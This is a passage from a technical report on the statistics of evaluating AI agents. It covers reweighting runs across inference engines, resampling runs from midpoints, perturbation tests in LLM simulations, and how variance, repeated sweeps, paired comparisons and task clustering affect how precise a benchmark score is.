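3. Raise e to the power of this sum. The result is the run's weight w. A weight of 2 means that the run is twice as likely on the reference engine.
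4. Average the outcomes using these weights.

With y equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the results are

estimated success rate = Σ wy / Σ w

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of runs on the reference engine that would give an equally precise estimate. For example, if four runs have weights of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and only the run with weight 8 fails, the success rate is 75% before weighting and 20% after it. The effective sample size is only about 1.5, because the 20% depends almost entirely on the failed run.

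Scoring a finished run is much cheaper than generating it, because the model can process many tokens at once and no tools have to run. The weights become more uneven as runs get longer, however. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, the effective share of the sample is

effective sample size / number of runs ≈ e^(−2D)

where D is the KL divergence between the engines over a whole run. At the 0.0008 nats per token that Yu and colleagues measured, 1,000 runs of 1,000 tokens are worth about 200 runs, and 1,000 runs of 2,500 tokens are worth about 18. At 10⁻⁸ nats per token, even 1,000 runs of 100,000 tokens would be worth 998.

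A large effective sample size can also mislead. Suppose the reference agent starts by running the tests in one run out of ten, while the agent on the cheap engine never does. If the engines otherwise agree, all 1,000 runs have the same weight and the effective sample size is 1,000, even though a tenth of the reference system's behaviour is missing. The average weight can reveal the problem, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.9.

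Some errors come from the scoring. A developer who saved only the text has to split it into tokens again and may get different tokens from the ones the model generated. Scoring many tokens at once can also involve different rounding from generating them one at a time, so the probabilities may differ slightly from those of the engine that customers use. The weights correct only for differences in the model's probabilities, so they don't account for other changes, such as a website that has changed since the runs.

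When the weights are too uneven to use, the individual scores can still be informative. The average of the sums from step 2, with the sign reversed, estimates D. A developer can also check whether the tokens with the largest differences between the engines are choices of wording or of command.

### Resuming a run from the middle

Reweighting counts every token, although many probably have no effect on the outcome. To find out when the outcome is decided, an evaluator can keep the first t steps of a run and have the agent redo the rest many times.

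This requires the saved context and a copy of the files and databases as they were after step t. The evaluator restores both, lets the agent continue 20 times, say, with new random draws, and counts the passes. The share of passes estimates q_t, the probability of success given the first t steps. The evaluator then does the same for many independent runs of the task, and splits the variance of the outcome into two parts:

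variance of the outcome = variance of q_t + average of q_t(1 − q_t)

The variance of q_t is the part of the outcome's variance explained by the first t steps, and the average of q_t(1 − q_t) is the part that remains. Suppose that after step t, half of the runs have a 0.9 chance of success and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The overall success rate is 0.5, so the variance of the outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Since q_t is always 0.4 away from 0.5, its variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The first t steps therefore explain 0.16/0.25, or 64%, of the outcome's variance.

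This share starts at zero, can't fall, and reaches 100% at the end of the run. If it jumps at one step, what happens at that step tends to determine whether a run succeeds or fails.

With few continuations, the estimated share is too high. Even if q_t were 0.5 in every run, pass rates estimated from ten continuations each would vary by chance, and the first t steps would appear to account for 10% of the variance. A standard correction subtracts this chance variation.

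Restoring the environment can also go wrong, for example if a login has expired or a background program is missing. The evaluator can check for this, because q_t averaged over all the runs should equal the agent's ordinary success rate. This check doesn't work if the evaluator resumes only failed runs. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone outside a simulation. The method also takes a lot of compute, since resuming 20 runs at five points, 20 times each, requires 2,000 continuations for a single task.

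In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled written answers in a similar way. They used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They started with one base answer to each question. At every token of that answer, they took up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and had the model complete the answer 30 times from each. Another model then extracted the final answers.

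On one question, continuations from points before token 34 of the base answer most often ended with the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney. At token 34 the base answer named Mia Sara, and continuations from there on nearly always ended with her. In a mathematics question, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". The share of questions with at least one abrupt change like these ranged from 0% in a coin-flip task to 63% in a task about joining the last letters of names.

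Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the probability of sampling a whole answer without picking a token that sharply shifts the distribution of final answers. With two possible answers, a sharp shift is one of at least 42 percentage points. The average probability was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Under the formula they print, this probability would rise as answers get longer, so they presumably calculated the figures with the usual formula, which multiplies the chances of avoiding such a token at each position.

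Some of the abrupt changes may be noise. Bigelow and colleagues describe weighting each sampled completion by its probability, but likely completions already appear more often in a sample. If they did apply these weights, they counted probability twice, and a single completion out of 30 could dominate the result, as in the example with the weight of 8.

The experiment shows turning points within one base answer per question, but measuring how much of the variance each step accounts for would require many base answers. Analysing each answer took about a million tokens, even though the answers were short and there were no files to restore. For agents, resuming after a few selected tool calls would be more practical than resuming after every token.

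### Making a change that should not matter

The most direct way to test an aggregate score is to change something irrelevant, repeat the evaluation and see how far the score moves. The evaluator might rename a temporary folder, list the tools in a different order or turn the instructions into bullet points. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, define the effect of a change as

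effect = average score with the change − average score without it

where both averages are over the random variation between runs.

The evaluator needs replicates of both versions to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. With 200 runs of each version on one task and a success rate of about 60%, chance often produces differences of five points and occasionally ten. A measured shift of five points is therefore not evidence that the score is sensitive to the change, or that it is robust, since the true shift could be more than ten. Ye and colleagues recommend deciding before the test how large a shift would leave the conclusion unchanged, so that the evaluator can collect enough runs to rule out anything larger.

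A change that looks irrelevant may alter the task, as when a reworded instruction has a slightly different meaning. Score shifts can also cancel out across tasks, so the evaluator should compare scores on each task as well as the average. Passing the test shows only that a score is robust to the changes the evaluator tried.

Two studies of interacting agents applied this kind of test. Both measured collective behaviour rather than task success, but the statistical problem is the same.

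### Twenty-two cars on a ring

In a 2008 experiment, 22 people drove around a circular track, told to keep to about 30 km/h, and stop-and-go traffic formed without any obstacle. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, simulated the experiment with the model GLM-4-Flash controlling each car on a 230-metre ring. Every half second, the model received the car's speed and its distance from the car in front, and chose how much to speed up or slow down. A conventional controller prevented collisions. Stop-and-go waves formed again, and the cars' speeds had a standard deviation of about 2.1 metres per second, compared with less than 0.001 when a standard traffic formula drove all the cars.

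The main runs began with a small disturbance, since one car started at 7.0 metres per second and the other 21 at 8.33. To find out whether this affected the results, Qi and Guan compared one such run with one in which every car started at 8.33:

| Metres per second | With disturbance | Without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds, first 90 seconds | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| Spread of speeds, last 90 seconds | 1.98 | 1.99 |
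| Mean speed, all 300 seconds | 5.42 | 5.75 |

They conclude that the disturbance leaves no measurable trace in the later part of the run. The spread of speeds supports this, but the mean speed is harder to reconcile with it. The mean speeds with and without the disturbance differ by 0.33, more than six times the standard deviation of 0.05 across three runs with the disturbance. Since the mean covers the whole run, stop-and-go waves that formed later in the undisturbed run might explain the gap. The mean speed for the last 90 seconds would show whether they do, but the comparison doesn't include it. The comparison also has only one run of each kind, so it can't show how much undisturbed runs differ from each other.

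The result may not hold with fewer model-driven cars. When the model controlled only five of the 22 cars and the traffic formula drove the rest, traffic flowed freely in five of 11 runs, with mean speeds above 7.88 metres per second, and became congested in the other six, with mean speeds below 7.53. An average over these runs would hide the two distinct outcomes, and a small push at the start might decide which one occurs. The disturbance test didn't cover this case because the model drove all 22 cars, a set-up in which traffic always became congested.

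The size of the ring also mattered. When the model controlled six of 22 cars, traffic became congested in all ten runs. When the ring was twice as long and had twice as many cars of each kind, none of three runs became congested by the same standard. So an aggregate can be insensitive to one change and still depend strongly on another.

### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five points and the other gets none. The prompt told each agent to act as a strategic player who maximises its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in its opponent. Ye and colleagues presented this persona as a prose paragraph, a bulleted list or a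 table, with 30 runs for each format.

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of their moves when the persona was written in prose and in 23.0% when it was written in bullet points. The difference of 75.2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 62.0 to 88.3, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Switching from prose to a table changed cooperation by only 1.2 points.

The wording of the personas differed slightly. The bulleted list has a separate instruction to "Stay strategic and competitive", while the prose only mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence. But the table contains the same instruction as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost all the time with the table, so the instruction alone can't explain the drop. The program also counted a reply as a defection if it couldn't interpret it after one retry, so part of the drop would be an artefact if the bulleted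 persona led to more unreadable replies. Counting the unreadable replies in each format would show whether it did.

Ye and colleagues also tested each model against four scripted opponents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and one that copies its opponent's last move. The table shows the absolute change in cooperation, in percentage points, for each change of format.

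| Model | Prose to bullets, two copies | Prose to bullets, scripted opponents | Prose to table, two copies | Prose to table, scripted opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 31.5 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7 | 7.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only against scripted opponents would conclude that the table matters more than the bullets, but the bullets matter more when two copies play each other. One likely reason is that two agents that begin by cooperating give each other no reason to stop, so their games don't show how they would respond to a defection. The figures for scripted opponents average the sizes of four effects, so random variation inflates them somewhat, but not by enough to explain 58.9 points.

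In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted, replied to each other and shared posts for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues again compared personas written as prose with personas written as bullet points. The GPT-5.2 agents chose the same kind of action in both versions 99.7% of the time, but the same agent to interact with only 55.1% of the time. The second figure is hard to interpret because two runs with the same format would also differ, and because cases where neither version of an agent picks anyone to interact with are counted as disagreements.

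Ye and colleagues estimated the shift in the aggregate from 30 pairs of runs, which makes it easier to interpret. They measured how strongly agents favoured others with the same opinion, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (interacting with nobody else). With prose personas, this preference was 0.194 lower for GPT-5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents changed their targets almost as often, with 59.3% agreement between the versions, but their preference for like-minded agents changed by only 0.002.

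## Repeated runs: what they estimate and how many are needed

Ye and colleagues used 30 pairs of runs to distinguish a real shift in an average from a chance one. The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on how much results vary from run to run, and on whether the score should describe only the tasks in the benchmark or also other tasks of the same kind.

### Where the error in a score comes from

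Suppose a benchmark has N tasks drawn at random from a large population, and an agent attempts each task K times. The agent succeeds on a given task with probability p. A single run scores 1 or 0, so the variance of its score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. The average score over K independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/K.

Let W be the mean of p(1 − p) over all tasks, or the mean within-task variance. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so let B, the between-task variance, be the variance of p from task to task. The average result on a randomly drawn task then has a variance of B + W/K, and averaging over N tasks divides this by N:

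variance of the score = (B + W/K) / N

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. More runs per task shrink only the W term, so once W/K is much smaller than B, further runs barely reduce the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this decomposition to work out how many times to repeat each question.

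If the evaluator only wants to know how well the agent does on these particular tasks, their difficulty isn't a source of error, because the set of tasks is fixed. The variance is then W/(NK), which the evaluator can make as small as they like by adding runs.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that this narrower question is rarely the right one. It suits a driving test with published questions, or a list of famous unsolved problems, but most benchmarks are meant to measure an ability. If an agent gives the same answers every time and gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, W is zero and every repeat of the test gives 50%. But another 100 questions of the same kind would typically give a score about five points higher or lower.

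### How much scores vary between sweeps

Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten sweeps of each agent, where a sweep is one run of every task. An agent's best and worst sweep scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model, scaffold and temperature. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points. The two measures are consistent, since the range of ten random draws averages about three standard deviations.

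At temperature 0, the standard deviation was higher than with sampling for four of the six model-scaffold pairs and the same for the other two. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The data show no visible benefit from greedy decoding, but they don't establish that it makes scores noisier, because differences of that size can easily arise by chance with ten sweeps.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even where it would work. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. If greedy decoding always produced the more likely outcome on each task, W would fall to zero but B would triple to 1/4. A single sweep would have the same error as before, and repeating the sweep would no longer reduce it.

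### Nine sweeps for two points, 36 for one

Papers often report improvements of two or three points from one sweep of each agent. If both agents are equally good and their sweeps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two sweeps has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. One agent will lead by at least two points about a third of the time.

To find out how many sweeps would settle the matter, an evaluator fixes two error rates. Bjarnason and colleagues allow a 5% chance of announcing a difference where there is none, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. On a bell curve these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. With σ for the standard deviation between sweeps and Δ for the true difference, each agent needs

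n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

sweeps, where the 2 appears because both agents' averages vary. For σ = 1.5 and a two-point difference, this is 2 × (2.8 × 0.75)² = 8.8, so nine sweeps. For a one-point difference it is 2 × (2.8 × 1.5)² = 35.3, so 36. Halving the difference quadruples the work. On 500 tasks, 36 sweeps of two agents come to 36,000 runs.

The number of sweeps needed also depends on the square of σ. Detecting a one-point difference takes eight sweeps at the lowest standard deviation in the study and 51 at the highest. The formula accounts only for variation between sweeps of the same tasks. Nine sweeps can therefore show that an agent is better on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, but may not be enough to show that it is better at repairing software of that kind.

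### DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym

DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks in R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between sweeps. We can use these figures to calculate the variance between tasks, B, and the variance within tasks, W. A single run of a randomly drawn task succeeds with probability 0.344, so its total variance, B + W, is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. Each sweep averages over 500 tasks, so the variance between sweeps is W/500, and W is 500 × 0.015² = 0.113. That leaves 0.113 for B, so about half of the total variance lies within tasks.

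| Runs per task | Standard error for these 500 tasks | Standard error for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| No limit | 0 | 1.5 points |

After ten sweeps, the agent's success rate on these tasks is 34.4%, give or take about one point. As an estimate for similar tasks in general, that figure is uncertain by about three points, and a thousand more sweeps of the same tasks would hardly reduce that margin.

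A common mistake is to treat the ten sweeps as 5,000 independent observations. This gives a standard error of 0.7 points, which is too large for estimating the average score on these 500 tasks and much too small for estimating it on similar tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured this error in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), using 99 programming problems, 16 models and five runs per problem. For the median model, treating all the runs as independent gave an interval about twice as wide as it should have been for those 99 problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

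### How well ten sweeps measure the spread

A standard deviation computed from ten numbers is imprecise. If sweep scores are normally distributed, an observed value of 1.5 points gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 2.7 points for the true value. With independent runs, the true value can't exceed 2.1, because above that W would be larger than the total variance. The share of variance within tasks could therefore be anywhere from a quarter to 100%, and detecting a one-point difference could take from about 16 to about 70 sweeps.

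Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, repeats advice to use at least 20 pilot runs to estimate variance. The advice comes from reinforcement-learning research, where a training run may yield only one final number. A benchmark sweep yields a result for every task, and Wang shows that these per-task results give a much better estimate of the noise than the sweep averages do.

The simplest version needs only two sweeps. Two runs of a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so W is half the share of tasks on which the sweeps disagree. If they disagree on 100 of 500 tasks, W is about 0.1 and the standard deviation between sweeps is about 1.4 points. This estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about 5%, compared with about 24% for one computed from the averages of ten sweeps.

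For DeepSWE-preview, the published pass@5 and pass^5 contain the same kind of information. The difference between them is the share of tasks on which five runs give mixed results, 52.9% − 15.5% = 37.4%. Writing w for p(1 − p), the chance of mixed results on one task is

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5w(1 − w)

Since w lies between 0 and 0.25, W must be between 0.075 and 0.100. That puts the standard deviation between sweeps at 1.2 to 1.4 points, slightly below the observed 1.5, and the within-task share at 33% to 44%. So "about half" was probably somewhat too high, and the limit on precision for tasks like these is closer to 1.6 or 1.7 points than to 1.5.

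### An agent that rarely changes its result

Scores can vary less between runs when an agent nearly always succeeds. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, scored 90.8 ± 1.8% over five sweeps of 50 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark.

If the 1.8 is a standard deviation, the scores appear to vary slightly more than DeepSWE-preview's, but a sweep here has only a tenth as many tasks. W is therefore about 0.016, roughly a seventh of DeepSWE-preview's. Three tasks that each succeed half the time would produce almost this much spread, even if the score on the other 47 never changed.

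More sweeps would therefore add little. If the 50 tasks were a random sample, the standard error for tasks like these would be up to 4.1 points with one sweep, and still up to 3.7 points no matter how many sweeps were run. Aggarwal and colleagues instead searched OSWorld's 295 tasks for a subset on which other agents' results resembled their results on the full benchmark. That should make the subset more representative than a random one, provided new agents struggle with the same tasks as the old ones. The variance formula does not give the size of the remaining error.

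### The intraclass correlation

The share of the variance that lies between tasks is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = B / (B + W)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. An ICC of 1 means that each task gives the same result on every run, and an ICC of 0 means that all tasks are equally hard for the agent. For DeepSWE-preview, the ICC is 0.5 when estimated from the standard deviation between sweeps, and 0.56 to 0.67 when estimated from the results by task.

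Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation (ICC) for agents that search the web. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA, which have short answers but may take many steps to solve. The ICC ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest of three levels, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on the easiest. They conclude that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 trials for structured tasks and after 32 or more for complex reasoning.

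These numbers are easy to misread as the number of runs needed for a trustworthy score. They describe how long the estimate of the ICC itself keeps changing, and much of that change comes from the formula. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate B by the variance of the task averages. With T trials per question, chance adds W/T to this on average, just as it inflates estimates from resumed runs, so the ICC comes out too high when T is small. Zhou and colleagues subtract the extra W/T. Applying the same correction to the published values for GAIA's hardest level gives:

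| Trials per question | GPT-4o, published | GPT-4o, corrected | GPT-5, published | GPT-5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.20 | 0.686 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.382 | 0.27 | 0.658 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.341 | 0.28 | 0.636 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.322 | 0.29 | 0.631 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 0.304 | 0.30 | 0.629 | 0.63 |

Two trials were enough for GPT-5. On the two easier levels, the corrected value for two trials is also within 0.02 of the final value for both models. Only GPT-4o on the hardest level needed more, probably because it solved just 6.6% of 26 questions. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that two or three runs per problem give a usable estimate of the variances.

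Mustahsan and colleagues also read a higher ICC as greater consistency, which can be wrong. On the hardest level, GPT-5's ICC is twice as high as GPT-4o's, but its within-task variance is also about twice as high (0.094 compared with 0.043). Two GPT-5 runs therefore disagree on about 19% of the questions, and two GPT-4o runs on about 9%. GPT-4o fails almost every question, so its runs usually agree, but its ICC is low because its success rate varies little between questions.

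For the same reason, their rule that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises would lead evaluators to reject sound results. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents, GPT-5 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o 63.5%, both with web search. GPT-5's ICC was lower (0.496 compared with 0.735), but with 64 runs per question, the gain in accuracy on those 50 questions is about 20 times its standard error. An evaluator who cares about consistency can report W directly, or the share of tasks on which two runs disagree.

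### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract their results task by task and average the differences. This is a paired comparison. Tasks that are hard for both agents then no longer add to the error. If D is the variance across tasks of the true difference in success rates, the variance of the average difference is

(D + W₁/K + W₂/K) / N

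where W₁ and W₂ are the two agents' within-task variances. D is small when the agents find the same tasks hard. An unpaired comparison has the sum of the two between-task variances in its place.

Suppose two agents both have the variances calculated for DeepSWE-preview from its standard deviation, and their success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

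| | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Paired | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

Pairing and repetition reduce different parts of the error, so they help much more together than either does alone. Wang finds the same on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. For a typical model with 50% accuracy, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points with neither method, 8 with either one alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

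Wang also compared two versions of a model, trained from the same checkpoint, on SWE-Bench-Verified. One version seemed better throughout training, but an unpaired analysis did not show a clear difference. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5. Because the averaging mixes slightly different models, it measures one training method's advantage across those five checkpoints, not at any single one.

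Repeated runs help a developer testing a small change to an agent more than someone publishing a single score. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, for the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow an interval by only 14%. That figure applies to a single model's score on new problems, where differences in difficulty dominate. When similar models are compared, most of those differences cancel, and what remains is largely run-to-run noise. Wang finds that reducing this noise by averaging can greatly increase the power of a comparison. Repetition also helps agents like DeepSWE-preview more than the models Zhou and colleagues studied, which wrote each program in one go at a low temperature. Based on DeepSWE-preview's results for each task, unlimited repetition would narrow its interval by roughly 18% to 25%.

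The same formula gives the number of tasks needed for a chosen error rate. Miller's version, with the error rates used above, is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + W₁/K + W₂/K) / Δ²

In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to about 7.5 points. No number of runs can bring it below 6.6. With SWE-Bench-Verified's 500 tasks, a two-point gain on tasks like these is detectable only if the difference in success rates has a standard deviation across tasks of less than 16 points, and a one-point gain only if it is less than 8. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, that standard deviation is 21 points, so neither gain would be detectable with 36 sweeps, or even 3,600.

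### Tasks that come in groups

Dividing by N assumes that the tasks are independent draws, but benchmark tasks often come in groups. SWE-Bench-Verified takes several tasks from the same software project, and an agent that understands the project's structure may do well on all of them. Five hundred tasks grouped this way provide less information than 500 unrelated ones.

If groups have m tasks each and the results of two tasks in the same group have a correlation of r, the variance of the score is larger by a factor of

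1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 groups of 25 tasks and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 3.4, which raises a standard error of 2.1 points to 3.9. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this effect from how much the scores in each group deviate from the average together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error of an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one.

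*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found signs of the same problem on SWE-Bench-Verified. With 75% of the tasks, too many comparisons between agents remained undecided. With 90%, the tasks covered more of the projects, and the number of undecided comparisons fell below the target. An evaluator who can run only part of a benchmark should therefore take tasks from every project rather than sample without regard to project.

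For a comparison on these very tasks, the groups don't matter, for the same reason that B doesn't.

### Small benchmarks

Intervals of two standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. It clearly fails when an agent passes all of 20 tasks, because the estimated variance is then zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

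In simulations with 100 tasks and one run each, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short, and so did clustered standard errors on small data. The Wilson interval performed well for single pass-or-fail results, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After 20 successes out of 20, both put the lower limit at about 84%.

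Bowyer and colleagues' warning about the shortfall is sound for the many agent benchmarks with only a few dozen tasks. But their description of it as "fairly catastrophic" is hard to accept at 100 tasks, where an interval about 10% wider would mostly correct it. Ignoring groups of related tasks can cause a much larger error. The Wilson interval doesn't apply directly to repeated runs, because it needs a pass or a fail for each task, not an average such as 0.6.

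Even when there are few tasks, repeated runs have to be averaged within each task before the results are analysed. Jarmak describes a comparison of two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks. After one run of each task, one configuration led by 0.054 overall, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. After three runs of each task, the lead on that task was zero and the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035. Jarmak then averaged the three runs on each task and analysed the five differences, which gave a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. Treating the 15 pairs of runs as independent would have ignored that they came from only five tasks. With only five differences, the interval has to extend 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean instead of the usual 1.96.

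### Dividing a budget between tasks and repeats

Suppose an evaluator can afford R runs in total, so that R = N × K. The variance for tasks like these is then

B/N + W/R

The first term shrinks with every extra task, while the second is the same however the evaluator divides the runs among tasks. So it is best to run as many tasks as possible once each, and to repeat tasks only when there are no more to add. For DeepSWE-preview, 500 runs give a standard error of 2.1 points on 500 tasks, 3.7 on 100 tasks with five runs each, and 5.0 on 50 tasks with ten each.

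The first of two reasons to repeat anyway is that the evaluator can't separate B from W with a single run per task. Without that separation, the evaluator can't say how precise the score is for these particular tasks, and can only put an upper bound on its uncertainty by treating all of the variance as noise. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes addressing this by spending part of a fixed budget on repeated runs. If the evaluator doesn't have to cover every task, the method skips a random selection of them to make room in the budget for repeats. It chooses how many to skip by weighing the information from repeats against the uncertainty about skipped tasks.

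New tasks also cost money to write and check. Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per task is then

K = √( (W/B) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run) )

If a new task costs as much as 100 runs, this gives about six runs for their median model, and about ten for an agent whose W and B are equal. The exact number matters little. In their data, if the best number were 16, using five runs per task instead would widen the interval by only 1.3%. But agent runs aren't always cheap compared with tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues put the cost of testing GPT-5.4 on one long computer-use benchmark at about $4,000, so nine sweeps would cost about $36,000.

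For a fixed set of tasks, the evaluator can save runs by repeating only the tasks whose outcomes vary. The best allocation, known as Neyman allocation, makes the number of runs on each task proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the agent's probability of success on that task. If the agent's outcome is certain on half of the tasks and it has a 50% chance of success on each of the others, all the repeats should go to the uncertain tasks. This halves the variance of the score compared with spreading the same number of runs evenly. The score must still weight every task equally, or the frequently repeated tasks would dominate it.

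But nobody knows p in advance. A task that fails twice in a row may still have a success rate of 0.3, since such a task fails both runs about half the time. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a pilot round to estimate each task's variance, drawing on results from the other tasks as well. It then gives every task at least one new run, even if the task looked settled in the pilot.

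### What the formulas assume

Dividing W by K assumes that the runs of any given task are independent. If a server returns a stored answer to a repeated request, ten runs may contain no more information than one. The formula also assumes that p is the same for every run, so the agent, engine, tools, time limits and grader must stay the same, or at least vary in the same way for every run. Dividing by N assumes that the tasks are an independent random sample of the work the evaluator cares about. Few benchmarks are such samples, so "tasks like these" often describes an imagined population that resembles the benchmark in every respect.

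An evaluator can partly check whether the runs are independent. If they are, the standard deviation between sweeps should be close to √(W/N), with W calculated from the results by task. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the formula gives 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the observed value is 1.1. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, it gives 1.2 to 1.4, and the observed 1.5 is well within the error of a standard deviation from ten sweeps. A much larger spread would suggest that something had affected many tasks in the same sweep, such as a slow server that caused tests to time out. The check can't detect a problem that affects every sweep equally, because the spread doesn't change.

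## Which statistics settle and which do not

An evaluator can use a set of runs to compute an average score, a ranking of agents, the best result, or the rate of some dangerous mistake. The number of runs needed depends on which of these the evaluator wants. A set of runs that is large enough to estimate an average to within two points may be almost useless for ranking two agents with similar scores.

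### Averages over many tasks

An average over many tasks settles quickly because good luck on some tasks offsets bad luck on others. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 32 working scientific programs, including simulations of molecules and of airflow around wings, and eight hours to make each one faster. An agent's reward is the share of the running time it saves, so making a program run twice as fast earns 50 points out of 100. The agent gets no points if the program is incorrect.

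Eight agents attempted every task in the benchmark's first version three times. An agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, depending on the agent, while the standard deviation of its overall score was only 0.6 to 3.9 points. If luck is independent across the 32 tasks, averaging should divide the variation by √32, or about 5.7, leaving 1.2 to 2.3 points. The observed range is wider, but a standard deviation computed from three numbers is typically off by about half.

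The same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds, but the agents in third and fourth swapped places, and those in fifth to seventh also changed order. Hy4-Preview won and Hy3 came last, each by about six points on average. Second place was less secure, and in one round DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash held it by only 27.9 points to 27.5.

Liu and colleagues compared 16 agents on a revised version of the benchmark, with a single run of each task. When they resampled the tasks, they found a clear difference in 64 of the 120 possible pairs, but not between any two neighbours in the table below the top two. Although they warn that this method covers only the variation between tasks, it also captures luck in the runs, because with one run per task that luck adds to the spread across tasks. The exception is disturbances that affect a whole sweep at once, which the method does not capture.

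Part of the variation comes from the grader. When Liu and colleagues rechecked and retimed finished programs, the overall score had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 between new runs of GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 between new runs of Hy4-Preview. Ten of the 173 programs switched between correct and incorrect, mostly because their numerical error was close to the limit.

### The success rate on one task

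A steady average can hide tasks that an agent passes on some runs and fails on others. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) paired each of 16 programming jobs with both a neutral and a bad-tempered simulated user, then ran one coding agent, based on the model GLM-5.1, five times on each of the 32 resulting cases. The agent passed the automated checks every time in 15 cases, failed every time in one, and had mixed results in the other 16. Yet the benchmark's overall quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94.

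Half the cases are unstable, though Podivilov and colleagues describe them as "a small set of unstable points". The index also makes the agent look steadier than its success rate does. It averages six scores: five from a language model that reviews the run, and one that is the pass rate on the automated checks. The results by case give a within-task variance of about 0.13, so the pass rate should have a standard deviation of about six points between sweeps. Because the pass rate makes up a sixth of the index, this variation moves the index by only about one point.

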